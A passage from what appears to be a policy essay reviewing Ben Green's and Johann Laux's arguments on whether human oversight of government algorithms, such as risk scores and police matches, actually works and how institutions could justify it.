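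In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveys 41 policies that require human oversight and argues that they rest on an untested assumption that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. People are poor at this, discounting accurate advice and relying on inaccurate advice. He cites police who followed incorrect matches they were responsible for checking, and judges who often departed from risk scores but usually made worse decisions when they did.

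His more serious charge is that requiring human oversight can do harm. He argues that it makes a flawed tool look acceptable without improving it. An agency may adopt the tool because a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails, while the vendor and the managers who chose the tool avoid responsibility.

Green proposes shifting the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all, and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only if the public or its representatives reviewed the justification and approved it.

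The hotline study is a partial reply to Green, since staff there did respond differently to wrong scores. Removing their discretion would have meant acting on more of the faulty scores. The study is compatible with Green's proposal, which allows human oversight wherever evidence supports it, and shows that such evidence can exist.

Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of AI* (2023), accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and proposes ways to improve oversight. He distinguishes people whose involvement is necessary for a decision from people who correct one that a system has already made or supported, because the two roles need different safeguards. He would also build distrust of the overseers into the institution, for example through collective decisions, limited terms and a duty to give reasons. His position is closer to Green's than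 it seems, but it keeps a larger role for the person in the loop.

Public approval under Green's approach takes time, and a panel can't catch faults that appear after it has approved a system. An agency would still need someone to monitor the system, and would need to keep measuring how well that person does.

His test would be hard to pass at present for causal estimates. An agency proposing to revive the Swiss system could show that caseworkers once ignored it, but that is not evidence of oversight. Before seeking approval, the agency would have to run the missing experiment on planted errors itself, perhaps as part of the caseworkers' training.
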